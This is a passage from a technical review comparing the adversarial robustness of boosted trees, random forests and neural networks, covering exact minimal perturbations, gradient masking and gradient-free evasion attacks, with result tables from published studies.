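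How much this matters depends on how far attacks overshoot the smallest change that works. Nobody has measured the overshoot for the 2015 network, but it is known for some boosted models. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* lists three values for each dataset: a lower bound, which is the solver's first estimate with fractional variables; the exact minimum; and the smallest change found by an attack that sees only the predicted labels. All are average L-infinity changes, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

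| Dataset | Lower bound | Exact minimum | Attack | Attack ÷ exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 0.064 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 1.05 |
| Diabetes | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 1.3 |
| MNIST 2 against 6 | 0.016 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 2.7 |
| Web spam | 0.0002 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 36 |

The attack's estimate was nearly right for the breast-cancer model but wrong by a factor of 36 for the spam model. Andriushchenko and Hein report a similar gap in error rates. On a boosted model that tells 1s from 5s, a random-search attack with a budget of 0.3 produced a robust error of 59.1%, while the exact robust error was 90.7%.

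These overshoots come from attacks that have no gradient to follow. A gradient attack on a smooth network has much more information, and Mądry and colleagues' finding that random restarts end at similar losses suggests that it usually gets close to the best result gradients can achieve. So the overshoot for the network is probably closer to the smallest in the table than to the largest. But tanh units flatten out when their inputs are large, which could stall the attack, as a flat output stalled Biggio and colleagues' descent on PDF detectors.

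The maxout model allows a cleaner comparison because it is equivalent to a very shallow neural network and the solver found exact minimal perturbations for it, as it did for the trees. Both tree ensembles ranked below it in robustness on all four distances, so on these images they are more brittle than at least one kind of network. They are probably more brittle than the three-layer network too, since its results were close to the maxout model's. The study's best-supported finding is that tree ensembles are brittle.

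### How far the result carries beyond this task

The comparison covers one pair of digits and one trained model of each kind. The task may also put trees at an unusual disadvantage, because ordinary training on MNIST sets thresholds very close to the pixel values for blank and full ink.

The network was small even for its time, with roughly 53,000 weights. It wasn't convolutional, unlike most image networks, and Kantchelian and colleagues trained it without dropout, a common method of preventing overfitting. There is some evidence that a larger, more modern network wouldn't resist evasion better. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that a large convolutional network was more accurate than a small one on unchanged images but lost accuracy faster as the attacker was allowed larger changes.

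Another weakness is that Kantchelian and colleagues chose each model's settings to minimise error on the test set itself, so the error rates in the table are somewhat flattering. This probably had little effect on the ranking, because they did it for every model. A more serious problem is that choosing settings by accuracy leaves robustness largely to chance. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments on the diabetes data, boosted trees of depth 2 and depth 8 had almost the same test error, 22.7% and 22.1%, but their exact robust errors at a budget of 0.05 were 44.8% and 83.1%. Kantchelian and colleagues included only one boosted model in their comparison, so it is hard to know how typical it was.

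Later work gives some support to the high ranking of the RBF machine. Yadav and colleagues tested kernel machines, the family that includes the RBF machine, with stronger gradient attacks than those of 2015. They also used a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking, and found it only in one type of approximate kernel model. On three image datasets, ordinarily trained kernel machines, including support vector machines with an RBF kernel, lost accuracy more slowly than fully connected and small convolutional networks. Earlier work that they cite had found that kernel support vector machines were not robust, and they attribute their own result for the RBF kernel partly to proper tuning.

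They also estimated the minimal perturbation for each image, using a binary search over attack budgets. Each estimate is only the smallest perturbation that an attack found, so a smaller one may exist. Yadav and colleagues note that certifying robustness is hard for both neural networks and kernel machines, because their decision boundaries are not convex. The RBF machine therefore only appears to be the hardest to evade. If the ranking is right, the most robust of the seven models is differentiable everywhere, while the two least robust are non-differentiable.

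### Exact robust errors of ordinary boosted trees

Andriushchenko and Hein extended exact measurement to more datasets. They fixed a budget and used the solver to check whether any evasion exists within it, rather than to find the smallest one. This check is easier and was about a hundred times faster on average, although their largest model still took 5.5 days. The table gives their results for ordinarily trained boosted trees of depth 4, with L-infinity budgets and all features scaled to the range 0 to 1.

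| Dataset | Budget | Test error | Exact robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 90.7% |
| MNIST 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 89.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% | 81.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% | 55.2% |
| Traffic signs, 100 limit against roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| Traffic signs, 30 limit against 70 limit | 8/255 | 14.2% | 31.4% |

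(For an eighth dataset, of RNA sequences, the paper prints two different values, 37.6% and 41.6%, at a budget of 0.025.)

On four of the seven tasks, a model with a test error below 2% can be wrong on more than 80% of inputs under attack. These error rates count every evasion that exists within the attacker's budget, so no stronger attack within that budget could raise them. The same is true of the 6.0% error for telling a 100 speed limit sign from a roadworks sign, so an ordinary boosted model does resist attack within the budget on that task.

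The table doesn't show that boosted trees are more robust on traffic signs than on digits, because the two models were tested at very different budgets. The sign model's budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, almost ten times smaller than the digit model's 0.3. Robust error can only stay the same or rise as the budget grows, so the digit model's error at 8/255 would be at most 89.6% and perhaps far lower, while the sign model's error might rise sharply at 0.3.

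Testing two models at the same perturbation budget can miss a large difference in robustness if the budget is too large. At a budget of 0.3, the breast-cancer model and the model for 2s and 6s have similar robust errors, 81.0% and 89.6%. But *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* trained its own boosted models on the same data and found that the average minimal perturbation was 0.210 for breast cancer and 0.057 for the digits, nearly a fourfold difference. A budget of 0.3 is well above both averages, so it is enough to fool either model on most inputs.

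The same problem affects comparisons with networks. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of MNIST images with a single gradient step of size 0.25. That network classified ten digits, while the boosted trees classified only two, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the trees' 89.6%. But at budgets this large, ordinary models of both kinds fail on most inputs, so it is hard to tell from their error rates which kind can be fooled by a smaller change.

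Andriushchenko and Hein had reasonable grounds for their choice of budgets. For images they followed the budgets common in research on networks, and for breast cancer they used Chen and colleagues' budget. For the diabetes and RNA data they reduced Chen and colleagues' budgets so that a robustly trained model could still have a test error close to an ordinary model's. The budgets therefore reflect convention and what a defence can achieve, rather than equal difficulty for an attacker. A change of 0.3 also means different things in different data. It turns a blank pixel in a digit light grey, but it moves a measurement in a medical record by almost a third of its full range.

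Feature scaling can also make a model look more brittle than it is. The average minimum change of 0.00076 for web spam is a fraction of each feature's full range. If a few extreme pages stretch that range, typical values cluster near zero, and a tiny scaled change may be noticeable in the original units.

Results are comparable only when the budget and the kind of data are the same. At a budget of 8/255, an attacker adds 17 percentage points to the test error on the two speed limits, but only 5 on the speed limit and roadworks. The two speed limits were also the easier pair to fool for boosted stumps.

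### No recent comparison on equal terms

No comparison published in 2025 or 2026 seems to give exact or certified values for both ordinary boosted trees and ordinary networks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* pairs an exact search on trees with attacks on networks, as the 2015 study did. Unlike in that study, the trees were harder to fool, which is the only ranking this pairing can prove. Yadav and colleagues compare kernel machines with networks and include no trees.

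Exact methods for trees have developed on their own. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions of input space in which changing a chosen set of features, such as age or gender, can shift a tree ensemble's output by more than a set amount. Their method handles ensembles of up to 100 trees and gives an approximate count with a guaranteed error margin. It measures how widespread the sensitivity is across the whole input space, whereas a minimal perturbation describes a single input. The researchers know of similar counts for neural network robustness but don't compare the two kinds of model.

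Andriushchenko and Hein compare the certified error rates of boosted trees and convolutional networks, but both kinds of model were robustly trained, so the comparison doesn't show how ordinary ones would rank. They also explain that exact values for networks are rare because the solving time grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. This makes exact measurement impractical for modern networks, but the network in Kantchelian and colleagues' study had only 150 hidden units. If those units were piecewise-linear instead of tanh, the network could be encoded as a mixed-integer linear program, and a solver could probably find its minimal perturbations on the same 100 images.

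## Experiments on networks with non-differentiable parts

Neural networks make it possible to test the effect of non-differentiability almost in isolation. An experimenter can add a step function to a differentiable network, measure how much harder evasion seems to become, and then attack the same network with a method that gets around the step. If the second attack succeeds within the same budget, the step only made the adversarial examples harder for the first attack to find.

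### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, did this for nine defences. These were all the defences in papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network and had no mathematical guarantees.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls a gradient obfuscated when the design of the defence causes gradient masking, and it distinguishes three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or a numerical error. Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences, so the gradient describes a slightly different network from the one that classifies the input. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, where multiplying many slopes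 gives a number too small or too large to use.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The budgets and datasets in the table differ, so it cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Cause of masking | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding of pixels | shattered | 0% |
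| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | shattered | 5% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones | vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a generated one | vanishing | 55% |

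The two defences that lived up to their claims both trained ordinary differentiable networks on adversarial examples. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a model's apparent robustness comes from masking. An attacker with more information, more steps or a larger budget should never do worse, so it is suspicious if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or a larger budget does not raise the success rate. An attack with an unlimited budget should fool any model on every input, since it can replace the whole image. A boosted tree model under PGD fails this test completely. It is also suspicious if random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

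### Replacing the step on the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass runs the input through the layers to get an output, and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of the layers from the output back to the input. A single step function makes the whole product zero because its slope is zero.

Athalye and colleagues leave the forward pass alone and replace the step only on the backward pass, using the slope of a smooth function that resembles it. The attack therefore always evaluates the real model, and only the direction of its next move is approximate. The simplest case is a defence $g$ that cleans up an image before a network $f$ classifies it. Since $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker can pretend that $g$ has a slope of 1:

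$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so it needs more steps, but the errors largely average out. Using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well against one defence and not at all against another. Lucic and colleagues' method for tree ensembles is closer to using the smooth function on both passes, since it follows the gradient of a smooth copy of the ensemble.

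### A layer of thresholds in front of a network

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel $x$ with $l$ bits, where bit $k$ is 1 if $x>k/l$ and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

Each bit in a thermometer encoding is the result of comparing one feature with one threshold, the same test a decision tree makes at a node. A weighted sum of the bits would be a sum of decision stumps. Unlike boosting, thermometer encoding spaces the thresholds evenly instead of fitting them to data, and it passes the bits to a neural network instead of adding them up.

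The designers attacked their defence with a gradient method adapted to discrete inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network kept 50% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Adding adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, raised this to 80%. Examples made on a different network lowered accuracy from 80% to 67%, even though this attack required less knowledge of the defended network.

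For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit with the ramp $\min(\max(x-k/l,0),1)$, which gives the original bit when rounded up. (The paper rounds it down, presumably by mistake.) Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, or to 1% with about half the budget. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. This is probably because the training had used the weaker attack.

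It isn't surprising that the thresholds protected so little. With ten levels and evenly spread pixel values, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can push more than half of the pixels across a threshold. Each crossing flips a bit, which changes the encoding as much as moving the pixel by 0.1 would. These flips are enough for the attack to succeed, even though the remaining pixels are out of reach.

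### Binarised networks

A binarised network restricts its weights and the outputs of its hidden units to +1 and −1, which saves memory and computing time. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) proposed robustness as a further benefit, partly because these networks seemed more nonlinear and discontinuous than ordinary ones. They trained the networks with the straight-through estimator, which treats each step as if it had a slope of 1 on the backward pass. An attacker can use the same estimator as a smooth substitute for the steps.

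The table shows the accuracy of their largest networks on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, without adversarial training. For the last column, the attacker made the adversarial examples using a separate smooth network trained to imitate the target.

| Network | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM on an imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarised | 78% | 39% |
| Binarised, with a learned scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

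Under direct attack, the plain binarised network looks far more robust than the full-precision one. But it did much worse against an attacker who had no access to its weights, which is one of the warning signs. Its apparent robustness seems to come from the large numbers that binarised layers produce. Adding a scaling factor that shrinks these numbers removed the whole advantage under direct attack (last row), even though the hidden units were still binary.

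Galloway and colleagues recognised this masking themselves. The final scores of a plain binarised network were about four times larger than normal, which saturates the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. They suspected that discontinuity caused a second kind of masking that was harder to overcome. After 1,000 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack, plain binarised networks still had 19% accuracy, while full-precision ones had fallen to zero much earlier. Choosing some weights at random on each pass raised one network's accuracy after 100 attack steps to 71%, but its accuracy fell to 38% after 1,000 steps.

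A later experiment in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) comes very close to the clean test. Gupta and Ajanthan attacked a fully binarised version of VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD left this network with 78% accuracy, or 59% after 20 random restarts, and left the full-precision version with 0.04%. They then multiplied the binarised network's final scores by a positive constant $\beta$ before the softmax. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the network's decision on every input stays the same.

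The gradient changes a great deal, however. It is the product of two factors,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}=-(y-p(\beta))^{T}\,\beta J,$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and $J$ holds the slopes of the scores with respect to the input. If $\beta$ is too large, the network is so confident that $p$ equals $y$ and the first factor vanishes. If $\beta$ is too small, the second factor vanishes. Gupta and Ajanthan give two recipes for a value in between, and with either of them PGD cut the accuracy from 78% to 0.02% or less.

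The network had the steps both before and after the change, so they cannot explain the 78%. Networks with binarised weights but ordinary activations showed the same pattern, and accuracy on one of them fell from 47% to zero.

Gupta and Ajanthan also ran Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients. A fully binarised ResNet-18, another standard image network, kept 21% accuracy under Square Attack but only 0.03% under the rescaled PGD. Withstanding a gradient-free attack is therefore also weak evidence of robustness.

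The wider literature is still divided on whether binarised networks are robust. *ARBiBench* (2023) lists one study that found them resilient and others that found their apparent robustness was false. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) treats the search for an adversarial example as a combinatorial problem. This suits the networks' discrete structure, but according to Gupta and Ajanthan it does not scale beyond small networks on MNIST.

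### Networks trained without gradients

The best remaining case for non-differentiability comes from networks that never had a gradient, even in training. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, built networks with real-valued weights and hidden units that output only a sign. Training minimises the 0-1 loss, which counts wrong answers. The algorithm picks some weights at random, tries changing each in turn by a fixed amount, resets the unit's threshold after each change to the value that gives the fewest errors, and keeps the best change. Different starting points give quite different networks, so the final model takes a majority vote among many of them.

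Of the networks discussed here, these are the most like a tree ensemble. They add up threshold tests, and training sets the thresholds by checking labels rather than by following a gradient. However, each test uses a weighted sum of all the pixels rather than a single pixel, as in a tree.

On two CIFAR-10 classes with a perturbation budget of 0.0625, adversarial examples made on an imitation of the target reportedly lowered accuracy by 27% for the 0-1-loss network and 83% for a comparable smooth network. On MNIST the drops were about equal. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020), by the same researchers, estimates minimal perturbations with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Over five images, the smallest L-infinity change it found averaged 0.14 for the 0-1-loss network and 0.06 for the smooth one.

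In *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, Yang, Yang and colleagues compared sign-activation networks with other models on ten X-ray and tissue images. The HopSkipJump attack needed an average L2 change of 22 for the best sign-activation network, 15 for a random forest, and between 11 and 13 for three ordinary networks. By this measure, the random forest was harder to evade than the ordinary networks on these images.

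These distances are upper limits on the minimal perturbation and may be well above it. For one CIFAR-10 image, HopSkipJump fooled the 0-1-loss network with an L2 change of 2.2, while another label-only attack needed 10.6. Xue and colleagues also capped the attacks at 100 iterations to save computing time, though a check on one image suggested that this did not affect the comparison. On the tissue images, the changes HopSkipJump needed were visible even for ordinary convolutional networks. Gradient attacks usually fool such networks with invisible changes, so the changes HopSkipJump found were probably much larger than necessary.

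White-box attacks on these networks have also been weak. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020) tests an attack that tries one hidden unit at a time, shifting all the pixels to flip that unit. On MNIST, the network kept 70% accuracy under this attack, but only 42% on adversarial examples made on an ordinary smooth network. Again, the attacker who knew less about the target did better, and Xue and colleagues concede that their attack may not be the most powerful one. In the same experiments, a linear classifier trained with the 0-1 loss fell from 81% accuracy to 1% on CIFAR-10. An attacker can read from its weights which way to move each pixel, so training without gradients gave no protection against a suitable attack.

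It seems feasible to design an attack better suited to the sign-activation networks, either by replacing each sign with a smooth function on the backward pass or by encoding the model as a mixed-integer program. A vote among 100 networks with 20 hidden units each contains 2,000 sign tests, fewer than in the boosted trees that Kantchelian and colleagues solved exactly, though each test here involves 3,072 pixel values and could be much harder for a solver. The follow-up *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks* (2024) also uses a black-box attack, this time on text. Until someone tries an adapted attack, it is hard to say whether these networks are robust or just difficult to attack with the methods used so far.

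Even if they are robust, the steps may not be the reason. Xue and colleagues point out that binarised networks also have sign activations but were about as easy to fool as smooth ones, and suggest that the training method makes the difference. *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021) separated the two factors in a network with a binary layer and an unusual training method. The training method alone accounted for its robustness to examples made on other models. (Under other black-box attacks, the result was different.)

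### Zero gradients in ordinary networks

Gradient attacks sometimes fail on ordinary networks too, so non-differentiability is not the only thing that defeats them. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained standard image classifiers, with no defences, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US ballot. When they ran PGD on a residual network (a common type of convolutional network), the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images.

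They traced the problem to the precision of computer arithmetic. For one marked bubble, the network's scores for "marked" and "blank" were 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax turns these into probabilities by computing $e^{49.2}\approx 2.4\times10^{21}$ and $e^{-48.6}\approx 8\times10^{-22}$ and dividing each by their sum. The second number is so small relative to the first that the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient depends on the difference between these and the correct answer, which is also 1 and 0, so the computed gradient is zero. In exact arithmetic the difference would be about $3\times10^{-43}$, so the function itself still has a slope.

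Mahmood and colleagues fixed this with a loss that uses the difference between the two scores and skips the softmax. The table shows the accuracy of a residual network under a stronger version of PGD with each loss. The network's training data included ambiguous marks.

| L-infinity budget | Usual loss | Score difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 17% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 65% | 0% |
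| 255/255 | 64% | 0% |

With the usual loss, the network seems to become more robust as the attacker's budget grows, and to withstand the attack even when the attacker may replace the whole image. An attack that works properly could not produce either result.

Some of the robustness survived the better attack and may have been real. The same kind of network, trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 with both losses. So did a linear support vector machine, and following the sign of the gradient is the best possible L-infinity attack on a linear model.

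Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to observe masking in models without a defence, but there are earlier cases, depending on what counts as a defence. In one, flat network outputs stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found another in networks trained to protect the privacy of their training data. This training limits the size of each gradient and adds noise, and with some settings PGD stopped improving before it had fooled the network on every image.

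A gradient can also mislead without being close to zero. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained an ordinary residual network on one-step adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The network's accuracy was 71% on unchanged images, 88.5% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. The loss rose sharply next to each image and then dropped again, so one large step in the direction of the gradient overshot the adversarial examples.

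### What carries over to trees

The most recent adaptive tests of non-differentiable networks involve spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses. Developers train them with a surrogate gradient, a smooth stand-in for the slope of the pulse function. Attackers use surrogates too, and an attack that fails with one may succeed with another. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the same surrogate as in training can make a network look safer than it is, so it tries several until one succeeds. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the surrogate to the state of the network.

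Attackers can also replace the non-differentiable parts of a tree ensemble with smooth stand-ins, but this is harder than in a network. In the thermometer-encoded network, only the first layer needed a stand-in, and the attack could use gradients from the differentiable layers after it to find which bits mattered. A tree ensemble has no differentiable layers because it consists entirely of step functions. Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaling cannot help either, since multiplying a gradient of zero by a constant leaves it at zero. An attacker has to smooth every split, as Lucic and colleagues did, or search without a gradient.

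The network experiments also can't show how far inputs lie from a tree's decision boundary. Thermometer-encoded and binarised networks are trained by gradient descent, using approximate gradients where necessary, so they may learn much the same boundaries as ordinary networks and be fragile for the same reasons. Tree learners set their thresholds without a gradient, so their boundaries could be quite different. Among the networks, only those trained without gradients are like trees in this respect, and their robustness is the least certain.

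## Attacks on trees that work without gradients

An attacker who cannot compute a gradient can try to estimate one. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is an attack that nudges one feature at a time and records how much the loss changes:

$$\hat g_j=\frac{L(x+\delta_j e_j,y)-L(x,y)}{\delta_j},$$

where $e_j$ selects feature $j$ and $\delta_j$ is the size of the nudge. The attacker needs the model's scores but none of its internals. On a neural network, the estimate is usually close to the true gradient. On boosted trees it is usually zero, because a small nudge rarely crosses a threshold, so ZOO can fail for the same reason as PGD. If the trees really are robust, other attacks that use the same scores should fail too.

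### Three attacks on the same models

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four datasets, one of phishing web pages and three of network traffic, and attacked both models with ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump. Square Attack changes a random group of features and keeps the change if it increases the loss. HopSkipJump needs only predicted labels. It finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search and takes random steps around that point to estimate which way the boundary faces, then uses this estimate to move closer to the original input. This resembles estimating a gradient, but at the boundary even a tiny step can change the label.

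A robustness index summarises each result. It is the model's accuracy under attack, averaged over all budgets up to a maximum:

$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon.$$

The maximum was an L-infinity change of 0.3 standard deviations. If an attack never works, the index equals the accuracy on unchanged inputs.

| Dataset (features) | Model | Accuracy, unchanged | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
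| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
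| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, ZOO had almost no effect on XGBoost, but Square Attack brought the index down to 0.362 within the same budgets. An evaluator who ran only ZOO would conclude that the model was nearly impossible to evade. Square Attack also used fewer queries, 150 per page against 980 for ZOO at each budget.

Rajhans and Khawarey checked whether ZOO only needed more queries. On the phishing data, they varied the share of features it probed from 12% to 100% and, in a separate test, the number of steps from 20 to 200. XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 throughout the first test and 0.920 throughout the second, while the random forest's fell slightly in both. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

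They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to piecewise-constant models. That is a little too strong, because neither test varied the size of the nudge. In the ten-pixel model with thresholds at 0.02, a nudge of 0.001 to a blank pixel never changes the score, however often the attacker repeats the query. A nudge of 0.03 crosses the threshold and lowers the score by 0.45, so using larger nudges can help the attacker.

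Tree depth may explain why ZOO works better on random forests than on XGBoost. On the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data, the forest's trees had up to 12 levels and XGBoost's had up to 6. Deeper trees can have many more thresholds, which makes a small change to the input more likely to cross one. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest instead that averaging makes the forest's boundaries smoother, but a random forest is a step function, just as XGBoost is.

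### How far these results go

The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was consistent when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison with five random seeds. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. The other figures in the table come from single runs on 300 test inputs, or 120 for HopSkipJump. The attacks also had different numbers of queries. This doesn't undermine the main result, since the attack that failed had more, but HopSkipJump might have done better with more than eight rounds of 20 random steps.

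None of the attacks had to produce a valid input. Many of the phishing features are yes/no properties of a page. If half of the pages have such a property, the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, and a budget of 0.3 standard deviations allows a change of 0.15. The attack can then succeed by changing a 1 to 0.85, a value no real page could have.

The experiment also does not rank trees against neural networks. Rajhans and Khawarey trained a small network on two of the datasets but attacked it only with FGSM and PGD, reasoning that black-box attacks are pointless when gradients are available. On the phishing data, the network's index was 0.610 under FGSM, well above XGBoost's 0.362 under Square Attack. Both figures are upper limits, and the network's true index may be well below 0.610, because PGD did worse than the one-step FGSM. That is a warning sign, which they traced to too small a step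 size.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran Square Attack on both kinds of model in *FraudBench*, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on standardised features. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the model ranks every fraud above every legitimate record, and roughly the share of records that are fraudulent if it ranks them at random.

| Dataset | Share of frauds or defaults | Neural network under attack | XGBoost under attack |
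| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card payments | 0.17% | 0.651 | 0.774 |
| Online payments | 3.5% | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| Loans | 20% | 0.121 | 0.179 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.6% | 0.003 | 0.109 |

XGBoost has the higher figure on three of the four datasets, but two of these leads mean little. On the card payments, each model's result had a standard deviation of more than 0.2 across three seeds. On the loans, both models ranked the records worse than chance. Of the other two datasets, XGBoost held up better on one and the network on the other. These figures also include altered records that break basic rules of the data, and the models' ranking changes when Zeng and colleagues discard them.

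Square Attack can also miss evasions. On the card payments, Square Attack left XGBoost at 0.774, while HopSkipJump brought it down to 0.002. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes, though, because it looks for the smallest change that flips the label and has no fixed budget of its own.

### Probing across thresholds

An attacker who has the model can read every threshold from the trees, so they don't need to guess how far to move a feature. Kantchelian and colleagues used these thresholds in a fast attack that complements their exact search. At each step, the attack changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and it stops when the label flips. Finding that feature and its new value is the slow part. Brute force would try a value on each side of every threshold and run all the trees each time.

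Their shortcut, called symbolic prediction, sends the input down each tree while allowing any one feature to change. At every test, the algorithm follows the branch that the input would normally take. It also follows the other branch if the input can get there with only one feature changed in total. Each leaf it reaches gives a feature, a range of new values for that feature and the resulting output of the tree. The algorithm then adds up the changes in output across all the trees to find the best single-feature change.

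The toy detector with two features shows how this works. The input (0.8, 0.5) scores 0.7, and three single-feature changes lead to a different leaf:

| Change | Tree affected | Old value | New value | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ below 0.6 | first | +0.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| $x_2$ below 0.4 | first | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| $x_2$ at 0.7 or more | second | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

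The algorithm picks the first change, which brings the score to −0.7 and evades the detector in one step. ZOO with a nudge of 0.01 would find a difference of zero for both features. Kantchelian and colleagues describe symbolic prediction as computing finite differences. ZOO does this too, but in symbolic prediction every difference spans a threshold.

Brute force takes $O(|f||\mathcal T|\log(|f|/|\mathcal T|))$ time per step and symbolic prediction takes $O(|f|\log|f|)$, where $|f|$ is the number of tests in the model and $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of trees. For 1,000 trees with 15,000 tests in total, symbolic prediction needs about 280 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. Kantchelian and colleagues call this improvement exponential, which it is not. The method was fast enough for them to make more than 11 million altered digits while training a single model, changing up to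 28 pixels in each.

Symbolic prediction is designed only to keep the number of changed features small, so it may change those features by a lot. It can also get stuck if the score falls only when two features change together.

### Moving from leaf to leaf

An attack with access to the trees can still change the input more than necessary. An early attack on single decision trees, by Papernot and colleagues, searches near the input's leaf for one with a different label. When Chen and colleagues tried it on a tree trained on breast-cancer data, the average L-infinity change was 0.368, compared with 0.189 for an attack that used only the model's predicted labels and an exact minimum of 0.173.

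The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, by Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and directly reduces its distance to the original input. Inputs that share the same leaf in every tree form a box whose sides are thresholds. The point in a box closest to the original input is easy to find because each feature keeps its original value if the box allows it and otherwise moves to the nearest side.

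The attack lists the boxes it can reach from its current box by changing the leaf in one tree. It discards those that the model classifies correctly and moves to whichever of the rest is closest to the original input. It stops when none of them is closer than the current box. Neighbouring boxes differ by only one leaf, so the attack can update the score with a single correction instead of rerunning the model. On a boosted model for all ten MNIST digits, the attack made about 159 moves per image and had about 368 neighbouring boxes to choose from each time. The full version also starts from 20 random points and tries random changes when it gets stuck.

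The leaf-based search avoids a problem that label-only attacks have with trees. Label-only attacks move along the decision boundary in small steps, and the boundary of a tree ensemble is shaped like a staircase. To reach a closer corner, an attacker may first have to move away from the original input, which label-only attacks try not to do. Changing a leaf can move several features at once and skip the detour. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh also tried a version that moved only one feature at a time. On the ten digits, its average L2 change was 0.229, against 0.108 for the leaf-based search without random changes.

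The next table compares average L-infinity changes on boosted models with standard training, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The random search, from Andriushchenko and Hein, uses the model's scores.

| Dataset | HopSkipJump | Random search | Leaf-based search | Exact minimum | Time per input, leaf-based | Time per input, exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
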